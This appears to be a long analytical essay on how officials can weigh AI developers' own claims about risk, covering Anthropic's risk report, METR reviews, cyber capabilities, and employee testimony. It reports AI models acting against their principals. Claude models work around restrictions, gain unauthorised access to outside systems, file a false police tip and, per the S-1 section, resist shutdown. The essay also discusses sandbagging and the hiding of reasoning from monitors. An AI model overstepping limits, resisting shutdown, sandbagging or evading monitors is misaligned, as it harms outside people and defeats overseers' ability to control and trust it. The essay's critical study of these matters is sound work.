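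Anthropic lists several ways in which this premise could be wrong. Its models might have stronger covert capabilities or recognise tests more often than it believes, and their abilities might change suddenly as it builds larger ones. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* also notes that Anthropic admitted exposing models' written reasoning to grading pressure during training, which could teach a model to leave unwelcome thoughts out of the text that monitors read.

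Anthropic also argues that its current models are not good enough to cause a catastrophe by any of the routes it considered, because a model would have to get many steps right in a row.

### What the models tended to do

The second premise concerns the models' inclinations. Anthropic accepts that it has seen misaligned behaviour, but regards most of it as excessive determination to finish a task, not pursuit of a hidden goal. It also argues that earlier models, trained in similar ways, showed no severe misalignment. When its researchers deliberately trained misaligned models, the bad behaviour was easy to spot. Anthropic acknowledged that the attack on Hugging Face had made it less confident in this part of the argument.

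The evidence on Mythos 5 was also incomplete. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had misbehaved during a hacking test. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off its safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic published its risk report on 14 August, before it had reviewed the transcripts, and published its assessment of them on 23 October.

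Anthropic could reasonably publish on schedule and deal with the new evidence later. But these runs came from one of the two models the report mainly covered, and a government had observed the behaviour directly. An official reading the report in August would have needed to know that its judgment about Mythos 5's inclinations did not yet reflect the transcripts.

### What monitoring would catch

The third premise is that Anthropic would probably stop a harmful attempt inside the company, because a misaligned model would likely try more than once, some attempts would be monitored, the monitors would flag at least one, and staff would respond in time.

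Even a fairly weak monitor can be effective against repeated attempts. If it catches each attempt 20% of the time and the attempts are independent, it has about a 99% chance of catching at least one in 20. But the attempts may not be independent, because a model that has found a blind spot can use it every time, which makes 20 attempts no easier to catch than one. Repetition also offers little protection against harm that Anthropic cannot reverse, such as a model copying itself to computers outside the company, because the model needs to succeed only once. Anthropic treats such cases separately and still considers them likely to be mitigated.

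Anthropic also concedes that it is hard to detect "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse work than it could. If a model sandbagged on safety research, the only sign might be mediocre results.

Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic disclosed an instance in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. The Next Web found a similar problem in the report's chapter on weapons, which says that filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not cover 133 million chats with contractors. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, so it was still open when Anthropic issued its February report. These disclosures are believable because they embarrass Anthropic. They also suggest that a company's description of its safeguards can differ from the safeguards it is running.

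### The access METR had

METR, the nonprofit that had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, published its review of the misalignment argument on 20 October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as "relatively lightweight". The reviewers relied only on the internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one. They therefore checked whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion, but had to take the evidence itself largely on trust.

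Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it, but did neither, even though the review was critical. After Anthropic commented on a draft, METR made small changes to wording and clarified some points, but kept all its conclusions. A right of veto can still distort the public record even if a company rarely uses it, because readers never see the reviews it blocks.

### Why METR agreed about the risk but not the report

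METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less weight to the other two premises, which concerned Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The second criticism is more damaging to the report's value as evidence, because an official learns little from a rating of "low" if Anthropic would have written the same thing even if the risk were moderately high.

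METR's reason for agreeing also affects how long the assurance lasts. If the safeguards had persuaded METR, it might have expected them to work on a somewhat stronger model too. But an assurance that depends on a model's limited capabilities has to be made again whenever the company builds a more capable one. The August report covers models as of 15 July, and Anthropic has released others since, including Opus 5.

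METR had raised related objections before. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment tests were. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February conclusion about the risk of AI automating AI research. Anthropic prepared revisions to both documents after METR's comments, so the reviews improved what the public could read. But in October it was still unclear whether the tests would catch a dangerous model.

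### What the public version left out

The internal report contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. After reading them, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read only the public version would therefore probably have trusted the monitoring too much, even if they reasoned correctly.

The public and private versions of the report's section on AI research also differed. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's policy sets a warning threshold at a doubling of the earlier rate of progress. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just under two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly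 Redacted*, 2026). METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

"Not yet by a factor of 2" is a fair summary of an estimate of 1.97, but it doesn't show how close the estimate was to 2. In both comparisons, the private version was less reassuring than the public one. Two cases are not many, but they give an official a reason to ask for the private version before relying on the public one.

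Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since a detailed account of what monitors miss could help a person or a model evade them. Anthropic said its redactions in the November work on AI research were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The October review was a shallow check, but METR published everything it wanted to about it. METR had far more access for the November work and checked much more deeply. Its conclusions were published, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

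Future reviews may be even more thorough. According to a Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic would have no veto over METR's published risk analysis. These terms did not apply to the misalignment review, which METR had agreed to do before the announcement.

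Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it has. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. He writes that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. These ties give more reason to doubt METR's agreement that the risk was low than to doubt its criticisms, because friends of the company would have had little motive to invent criticisms.

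### How Anthropic searched for incidents

Anthropic's experience in the summer of 2026 shows how hard it is for a developer to find all the misbehaviour in its own records. On 30 July, it disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during hacking tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had connected it to the internet.

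Anthropic had found these cases by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which the company thought Claude could have been online. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. This turned up the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

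The second search is much stronger evidence than the first, partly because it found the four known incidents again. But this does not show how many unknown incidents a search would miss, especially if they look different from the known ones. Claude was also reviewing the work of other Claude models and might share their blind spots. METR's request for transcripts led to the discovery of the fourth incident before METR had reviewed anything, which suggests that preparing for an outside check can expose gaps.

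### Actions on real websites

A month later, Anthropic published another group of cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), dated 9 October, covers four kinds of behaviour:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token;
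- using link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

In most cases, Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local US government agencies, including the State Department site that received the visa applications. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and it gave less detail than it otherwise would have. Outsiders therefore could not compare accounts unless the agencies came forward.

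The September search had found no other cases "of similar or worse severity", and Anthropic considers the October cases significantly less severe. These statements are consistent, but a reader in September could easily have taken the first to mean that little was left to disclose.

Anthropic wrote that the cases it had identified "to date" had "minimal real-world impact", but it still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). This was sensible, because the same behaviour could have done more harm on another occasion. It is also some evidence that the company took the cases more seriously than the word "minimal" implies.

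### The false tip to Philadelphia police

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune (2026) reported that the tip was marked as spam, and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic was right that this tip did little damage, but the police were objecting to the two months in which they had a false statement in their files and did not know where it came from. If detectives had believed the tip, they could have spent that time following it or suspecting someone innocent. The spam label limited the harm, and nothing suggests that Anthropic had anything to do with the label.

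As with OpenAI's Medicare breach, the dates do not show whether the company was slow to detect the action or slow to report it. Slow detection would raise more concern about Anthropic's monitoring, because Anthropic argues in the August report that staff would probably catch a harmful attempt early enough to prevent a catastrophe. A test that sends a form to an outside website is less closely guarded than the internal systems in that argument, and the tip was not an attempt at catastrophe. Even so, two months is a long time for such an action to go unnoticed or unreported.

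### Reporting an event and vouching for safety

Anthropic needed only one transcript to establish that Claude sent the tip, and the police could check their own copy of the tip. Finding more cases later would not make that report false. The claim that catastrophic risk is low is much harder to support, because it covers behaviour nobody has seen in situations nobody has tested. Anthropic could record every known incident accurately and still be wrong about the risk. An official can check an incident report against the records of whoever was affected, but to check the claim that risk is low, they would need to know what the company's tests and monitors would miss.

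The company's explanation of an event also needs separate scrutiny. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) attributed the July and August incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. But in a letter to Congress, Anthropic had described incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". A legislator who accepted that explanation would have concluded that the remedy was to configure tests properly. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic later walked the letter back, and that Amodei agreed in October that the company could have handled it better.

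## When companies announce that their own models are dangerous

Anthropic had little to gain from revealing that Claude had sent the police a false tip, and the usual worry about incident reports like that one is that the company is playing something down. But a developer can gain a good deal by announcing that its newest model is too good at hacking to release, so critics suspect companies of exaggerating in such announcements.

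### Why a company might exaggerate

The same ability often makes a model both dangerous and valuable. A model that can break into a server can also test the server's defences for its owner, and it is probably good at other difficult programming. A company that warns about the danger is therefore also advertising its product. If the company then withholds the model for safety reasons, few people can test the claim.

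In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, quoted someone who thought Anthropic's announcement about Mythos "smells overhyped" because outsiders could not evaluate the model and did not know how much humans had helped it. Marcus cautioned that a model does not need human-level general intelligence to do harm.

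Investors are another audience. Associated Press reporter Ortutay (2026) writes in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that AI's enormous risk, combined with its enormous potential, is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point.

A frightening claim can also create demand for rules that hurt competitors. Darren Kimura raised this possibility when OpenAI asked California to widen SB 53. OpenAI partly supported his argument when it said, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, that tighter security for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that has already paid for such measures has a reason to want the law to require them of its rivals too.

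Anthropic's safety policy is similarly ambiguous. It separates what the company plans to do itself from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to the stricter ones alone. A company could take this position because it wanted to burden its rivals, or because it sincerely believed that slowing down alone would let a less careful developer take the lead.

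The regulatory argument is weaker for a law like SB 53, which does not fine smaller developers. It is also about who would benefit from a rule, not whether the models can do what the companies claim.

### What a warning can cost

Warnings can also harm the companies that issue them. California's attorney general built much of his case against OpenAI on the company's own disclosures. When the Commerce Department blocked foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, Anthropic had spent two months publicly describing how well the Mythos family could hack. Those statements probably did not reassure officials.

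A company that restricts a model gives up sales. OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model in August until it had stronger security controls, then at first limited Astra's most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Steps like these are better evidence of danger than a warning alone, because a company that only wanted attention could issue the warning and sell the model anyway.

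But restricting a model can cost a company less in lost sales than it appears to. Mills (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic has acknowledged underestimating its need for computing power. A company that is short of computing power loses less by keeping a computationally demanding model from most customers. To judge how strong a restriction is as evidence of danger, an official would need to know what the company could otherwise have sold.

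### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because of its hacking ability. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in every major operating system and web browser. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model so they could secure their own software. The programme included up to $100 million in free usage credits, which were a real expense but also introduced the model to large potential customers.

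Anthropic claimed "a leap" in finding flaws and in exploiting them, and an attacker needs both skills. For example, an attacker might find a line of code that mishandles memory, then exploit it by working out the exact input that gives them control of the computer.

The research organisation Epoch AI compiled the public evidence on each skill in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026). It combined about 15 cybersecurity tests, most of which measure exploitation, into a single index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: three to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval: one to five months).

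Some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview and had not caused a catastrophe. Epoch AI found two reasons for the similar scores. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Both models also scored near the maximum on several tests, which were too easy to show a difference between them.

Epoch AI is independent of Anthropic, but some of its data came from developers. Four sets of tests accounted for much of the jump. One was Anthropic's own, and Epoch AI took the model's perfect score on it from an Anthropic statement. Another came from the UK AI Security Institute, which ran the model itself on simulated computer networks. On one network, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. The institute called the model "a step up" over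 earlier ones in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. However, as the journalist Tom Quinn pointed out, the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. It is unclear how much of this increase is due to the new model, because Project Glasswing also led to far more spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The security startup AISLE claims that some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, though recognising a flaw is often easier than finding it in a large program.

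Project Glasswing's partners also gave mixed accounts. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers but found that it had uncovered no new classes of flaw. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited tool for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The project's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw "no evidence" that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. Curl is an unusually hard test because other AI scanners had already searched its code.

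Epoch AI concluded that the jump in exploitation was real and that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The model's main advantages there were probably fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws mattered. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whose organisation had published an explainer on the model that critics called alarmist, put the chance that its abilities had been overstated at "50/50" in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

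An official would therefore have been wrong to dismiss the April announcement's claims about exploiting flaws as marketing, though the announcement probably overstated the improvement in finding them. Public test results could not have settled the matter in April, because some of the tests that best separated the models came out later.

### The December statement on cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made a more alarming claim with much less public evidence. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said they had promptly told the US government and that the public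 faced no immediate threat.

The US government spoke before the companies did. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the most sensitive US networks, urged their operators to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. It cited discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to it. The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the British agency had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse would not say who had made it, but the companies disclosed that two days later.

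The statement advertises the companies' unreleased models, but publishing the methods would probably have impressed people more. Anthropic did publish its methods in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use at the time, so publication carried little risk. The December findings concern algorithms in use, which is a good reason to keep the methods secret.

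### How a government can check a secret discovery

Officials can sometimes test an attack without learning how it works. Suppose a company claims that it can forge digital signatures. Officials can create a new pair of keys, keep the private key, and give the company the public key and a message of their choice. If the company returns a valid signature, the attack works, because the chance of guessing one is negligible.

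The cryptographer Matthew Green describes a similar test in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). Anthropic's July attack on a weaker version of HAWK runs in a few hours, so anyone with the code can check that it recovers keys and signs chosen messages.

Other weaknesses are serious but would take too much computation to demonstrate. If an attack reduced the work of breaking a cipher from 2^128 steps to 2^100, breaking it would be about 270 million times faster, but a machine that performed 10^18 steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. Officials could run the attack on a smaller version of the cipher, but they would also have to check the argument that the attack works on the full version.

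A company can help by writing its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Green warns that such a proof is only as good as the theorem it proves. A human expert often has to confirm that the formal statement means what the company says it means. Governments employ cryptographers with security clearances who can do this in secret.

Whitehouse's published remarks do not show which kind of check anyone made, or whether the British agency repeated the work or relied on the NSA. His confirmation still strengthens the evidence considerably, because neither company controls his agency and the agency would be embarrassed if the discovery turned out to be false. But it is not fully independent, because security agencies already wanted organisations to adopt post-quantum cryptography faster. Whitehouse used the discovery to argue that Britain's deadlines "aren't optional".

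### What the public cannot judge

People outside the government and the two companies still cannot tell which systems are at risk. Bitcoin, for example, uses elliptic-curve mathematics to prove that an owner has authorised a payment. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the companies did not say whether their findings affect it. Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply that week, while shares in cybersecurity companies rose.

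The official warnings also seemed to conflict. The NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, but on the same day it joined two other federal bodies in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". These statements can both be true because an adversary can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later, which matters more for state secrets than for most people's bank accounts.

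*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the 5 December statement as part of a coordinated effort to calm these fears. The companies and officials agreed that the public was safe, but their opinions were not independent, because the companies had consulted the government on what to disclose and when.

The companies gave no dates, so the public cannot check whether they told the NSA "promptly", although the NSA knows when it heard from each company and could ask for records of each discovery. The companies credit "researchers" who were testing models, so the public also does not know how much of the work the models did. A weakness that a model found by itself would be more worrying than one that expert cryptographers found with some help from AI, because far more people could repeat the model's discovery. The companies also did not say whether they had found the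 same weakness. A shared finding would make each claim more believable.

Both companies also brought forward their own switch to post-quantum cryptography, from several years away to the first half of 2027. Moving sooner is expensive, so they presumably believe the danger is real. But Britain kept its existing timetable, under which organisations should move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030.

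### Anthropic's warnings to investors

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission that describes the main risks to investors. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and amended it twice in November before selling shares. Risk factors filled 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing.

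On loss of control, Anthropic warned that autonomous AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It also warned about its own operations, where Claude writes much of the code and does a growing share of the research, including safety research. Misaligned behaviour could undermine that work or introduce flaws into future models, and models could end up "operating outside of our intended controls" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon, and Dario Amodei’s*). Anthropic added that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, so its ability to measure their alignment might decline.

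Anthropic listed malicious software, phishing and attacks on infrastructure as forms of misuse, and warned that misuse in biology could do even greater harm. It also doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover the cost of a catastrophic AI incident.

Most of these warnings are about what could happen, but some report what models have already done. Anthropic disclosed that AI models, including its own, had shown behaviour resembling blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down. It also described break-ins by its models during hacking tests. In one, a model used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and read someone's personal information.

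Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, makes the opposite complaint from Marcus's source. He thinks Anthropic played down the danger to sound like a normal company, and notes that it mentioned existential risk only briefly. Dario Amodei has publicly put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, a much stronger claim than saying AI "could" pose such a risk.

The warnings did not scare investors away. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). This weakens the argument that a company would never exaggerate a danger because doing so would lose it money, at least where investors are concerned.

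### How securities law affects what companies disclose

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement misstated something important to investors or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake. Specific warnings help the company in court, because buyers who were told what might go wrong will find it harder to argue that a forecast misled them.

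Exaggerating a risk is much safer than understating it, because exaggeration tends to lower the price buyers pay, and they would struggle to show that it cost them money. Lawyers therefore have good reason to list every danger they can think of, and an official should not treat a risk factor as a sign that the company considers the danger likely.

Vague warnings protect a company less once the danger has materialised, because saying that a problem may occur when it already has can mislead investors. In 2021, a federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit against Google's parent company, Alphabet, to proceed, partly because Alphabet had allegedly presented a risk as hypothetical after discovering a real security problem.

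Anthropic's changes to one risk factor, which concerns the company's threshold for AI doubling its rate of progress, fit this pattern. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three versions of the risk factor, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports the new wording in the second version.

| Filed in 2026 | Would Anthropic notice faster progress in time? | Had it met the threshold? |
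|---|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not | It did not yet warn that it might meet the threshold imminently |
| 2 November | It had failed to in the past | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had failed to in the past | Yes, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

Within 15 days, Anthropic had admitted a failure that had at first been only a possibility, and had declared that it had met an important safety threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement of this in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so a government that followed only Anthropic's safety publications could have missed it.

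The admission deserves more weight than the general warnings, because it describes something that had already happened and Anthropic could face lawsuits if it were false. The threshold decision depends on forecasts, and Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected. The SEC did not check either statement, and Anthropic had to state on the cover of its prospectus that no regulator had "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of its contents.

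The law also protects investors, whose interests differ from the public's. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. An incident could endanger people but be too small to matter to its shareholders, and securities law might then not require the company to mention it.

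## Employees and whistleblowers as witnesses

Neither securities law nor SB 53 requires a company to tell the public about every danger it knows of. An employee who has read the logs, or sat in the meeting where managers discussed them, can tell outsiders what the company left out. But employees also have opinions about the future, disputes with their managers, and friends at rival companies. Most of their public statements in 2026 were opinion, and only a few described something they had seen.

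### The warnings of 2024

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had recently left, refused to sign even though he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the clause and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Vox then published company documents with his signature that contained such provisions. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

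The following month, 13 people who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind published an open letter, seven of them under their own names, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They argued that without effective government oversight of the companies, current and former employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable". They asked the companies to set up anonymous channels for raising concerns and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. The signatories said they needed more than ordinary whistleblower laws, which mainly cover illegal conduct, because many of the risks that worried them did not involve breaking the law.

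William Saunders, one of the signatories, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that September. He said that for long periods while he worked at OpenAI, hundreds of engineers could have bypassed its access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He also thought artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most work as well as people, could arrive in as little as three years.

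The complaint about the exit agreements was right, and anyone could confirm it because the documents survived. The public still cannot check what Saunders said about access controls, because the evidence would be in OpenAI's old security records. OpenAI's agents took administrator control of an internal service in July 2026, but that involved a different weakness in different systems. The deadline for his forecast is September 2027.

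The events of 2026 fit less well with the letter's description of employees as one of the few checks on the companies. The public first heard of the Hugging Face attack from the victim, and learned most of the rest from OpenAI and outside investigators. As far as is publicly known, nobody on the OpenAI team that noticed the first warning signs in May alerted anyone outside the company.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

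On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, employees of several AI developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately ..." automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

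The signatories gave three reasons. The leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, the results might then improve faster than anyone can understand or control, and competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet.

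GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the signatory list on the first day in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*. The list then had 1,134 signatures, of which 267 (about 24%) were anonymous. Anthropic employees had contributed 533, OpenAI employees 330, Google employees 191 and Meta employees 62. The total rose to 1,224 by 29 July and 1,386 by 19 September.

About 88% of the September signatories had signed within two days. Over the next seven weeks, METR and Redwood published their findings about the faked logs and OpenAI disclosed more incidents, but only 162 more people signed. The total probably reflects how many people the organisers reached in July more than how employees reacted to new evidence.

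Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes estimates by Andrew Trask of the share of each company's staff who had signed by the first evening:

| Company | Signatures | Staff, according to LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
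| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

These shares are rough. LinkedIn counts anyone who lists the company as their employer, and the Google row seems to compare signatures from across Google with a staff total much smaller than Google's whole workforce. The table also doesn't measure how many employees share the statement's view, since many of the other 96% may share it but never have seen the statement, or may avoid petitions on principle.

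The signatories also differ in what they could know. They include Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, who have access to nearly everything their companies learn about their models. They also include a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers focused on prominent people, and that far more than 4% of them signed.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the same need. OpenAI said AI progress might one day become so fast that the world would have to pace it, and that it hoped to help the government develop the means to do so. Employees who signed were therefore publicly agreeing with their employers, which takes much less courage than contradicting them. The 267 people who withheld their names may still have worried about the consequences, or wanted privacy.

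The companies' endorsement also means the statement could serve their interests. A government scheme to pace the whole industry would spare each company the competitive disadvantage of slowing down alone. The signatories may still be sincere, but it doesn't follow that they must believe what they signed because signing could only hurt them.

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, criticised the broad wording. He argued that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of test environments and hack other companies, while some signatories meant AI that could wipe out humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is ambiguous, but considers this a strength because it let people with different views sign. That helps a petition, but it makes the statement weaker as testimony, because each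 signature tells readers less about what the signer believes.

The signatories did not name a model, a date, an incident or a company that had done something wrong. Some added personal comments. In one of the more concrete ones, Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, wrote that two tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym, show that AI agents can now find and exploit flaws in real software. That is useful evidence, but it concerns published tests. Most of the other comments the organisers displayed are forecasts or appeals for coordination.

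*Pacing the Frontier* is therefore good evidence that more than a thousand people in the industry were worried about losing control of future systems. It contains nothing an investigator could check to find out whether anyone had already lost control. The 1,386 people also did not reach this view independently, since they work together, read the same news and had all just heard about the Hugging Face attack.

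### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon, whose name is on the July list, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. His resignation letter drew more than 100 million views on X within days and helped unite three senators with very different views on AI behind one bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

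Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could become too powerful for people to control. In an interview for CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, he said that AI development "doesn't look that different" from science fiction films such as *The Terminator*. He would have learned a good deal from his work about how quickly models were improving, but less about whether Anthropic's monitoring worked. The warning that made him famous was about what might happen later.

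David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained in The Atlantic in early October why he had quit. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", an approach he thought was no longer safe for more capable models. He cited the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. He wrote that his former colleagues were smart and hard-working, but that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care.

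Robinson wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, and improving live monitoring of its models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

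That same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new version of Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests. This counts somewhat against Robinson, because a company that cared only about speed would have released it. He could answer that careful engineers would have found the problem well before the launch was close.

### The source of the "irreversible loss of control" warning

In its lawsuit against OpenAI, the California Attorney General's Office attributes a warning about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" to "current and former employees of OpenAI". A judge who read only this would probably think a group of staff had reported what they saw inside the company.

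The sentence matches, word for word, one in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), published on 9 September. Paul Christiano helped develop a central method of training language models on human feedback at OpenAI. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit from which METR later grew. He therefore wrote the statement as a former employee who was about to join the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee. Current employees may have repeated his words, but the state does not name any in that paragraph.

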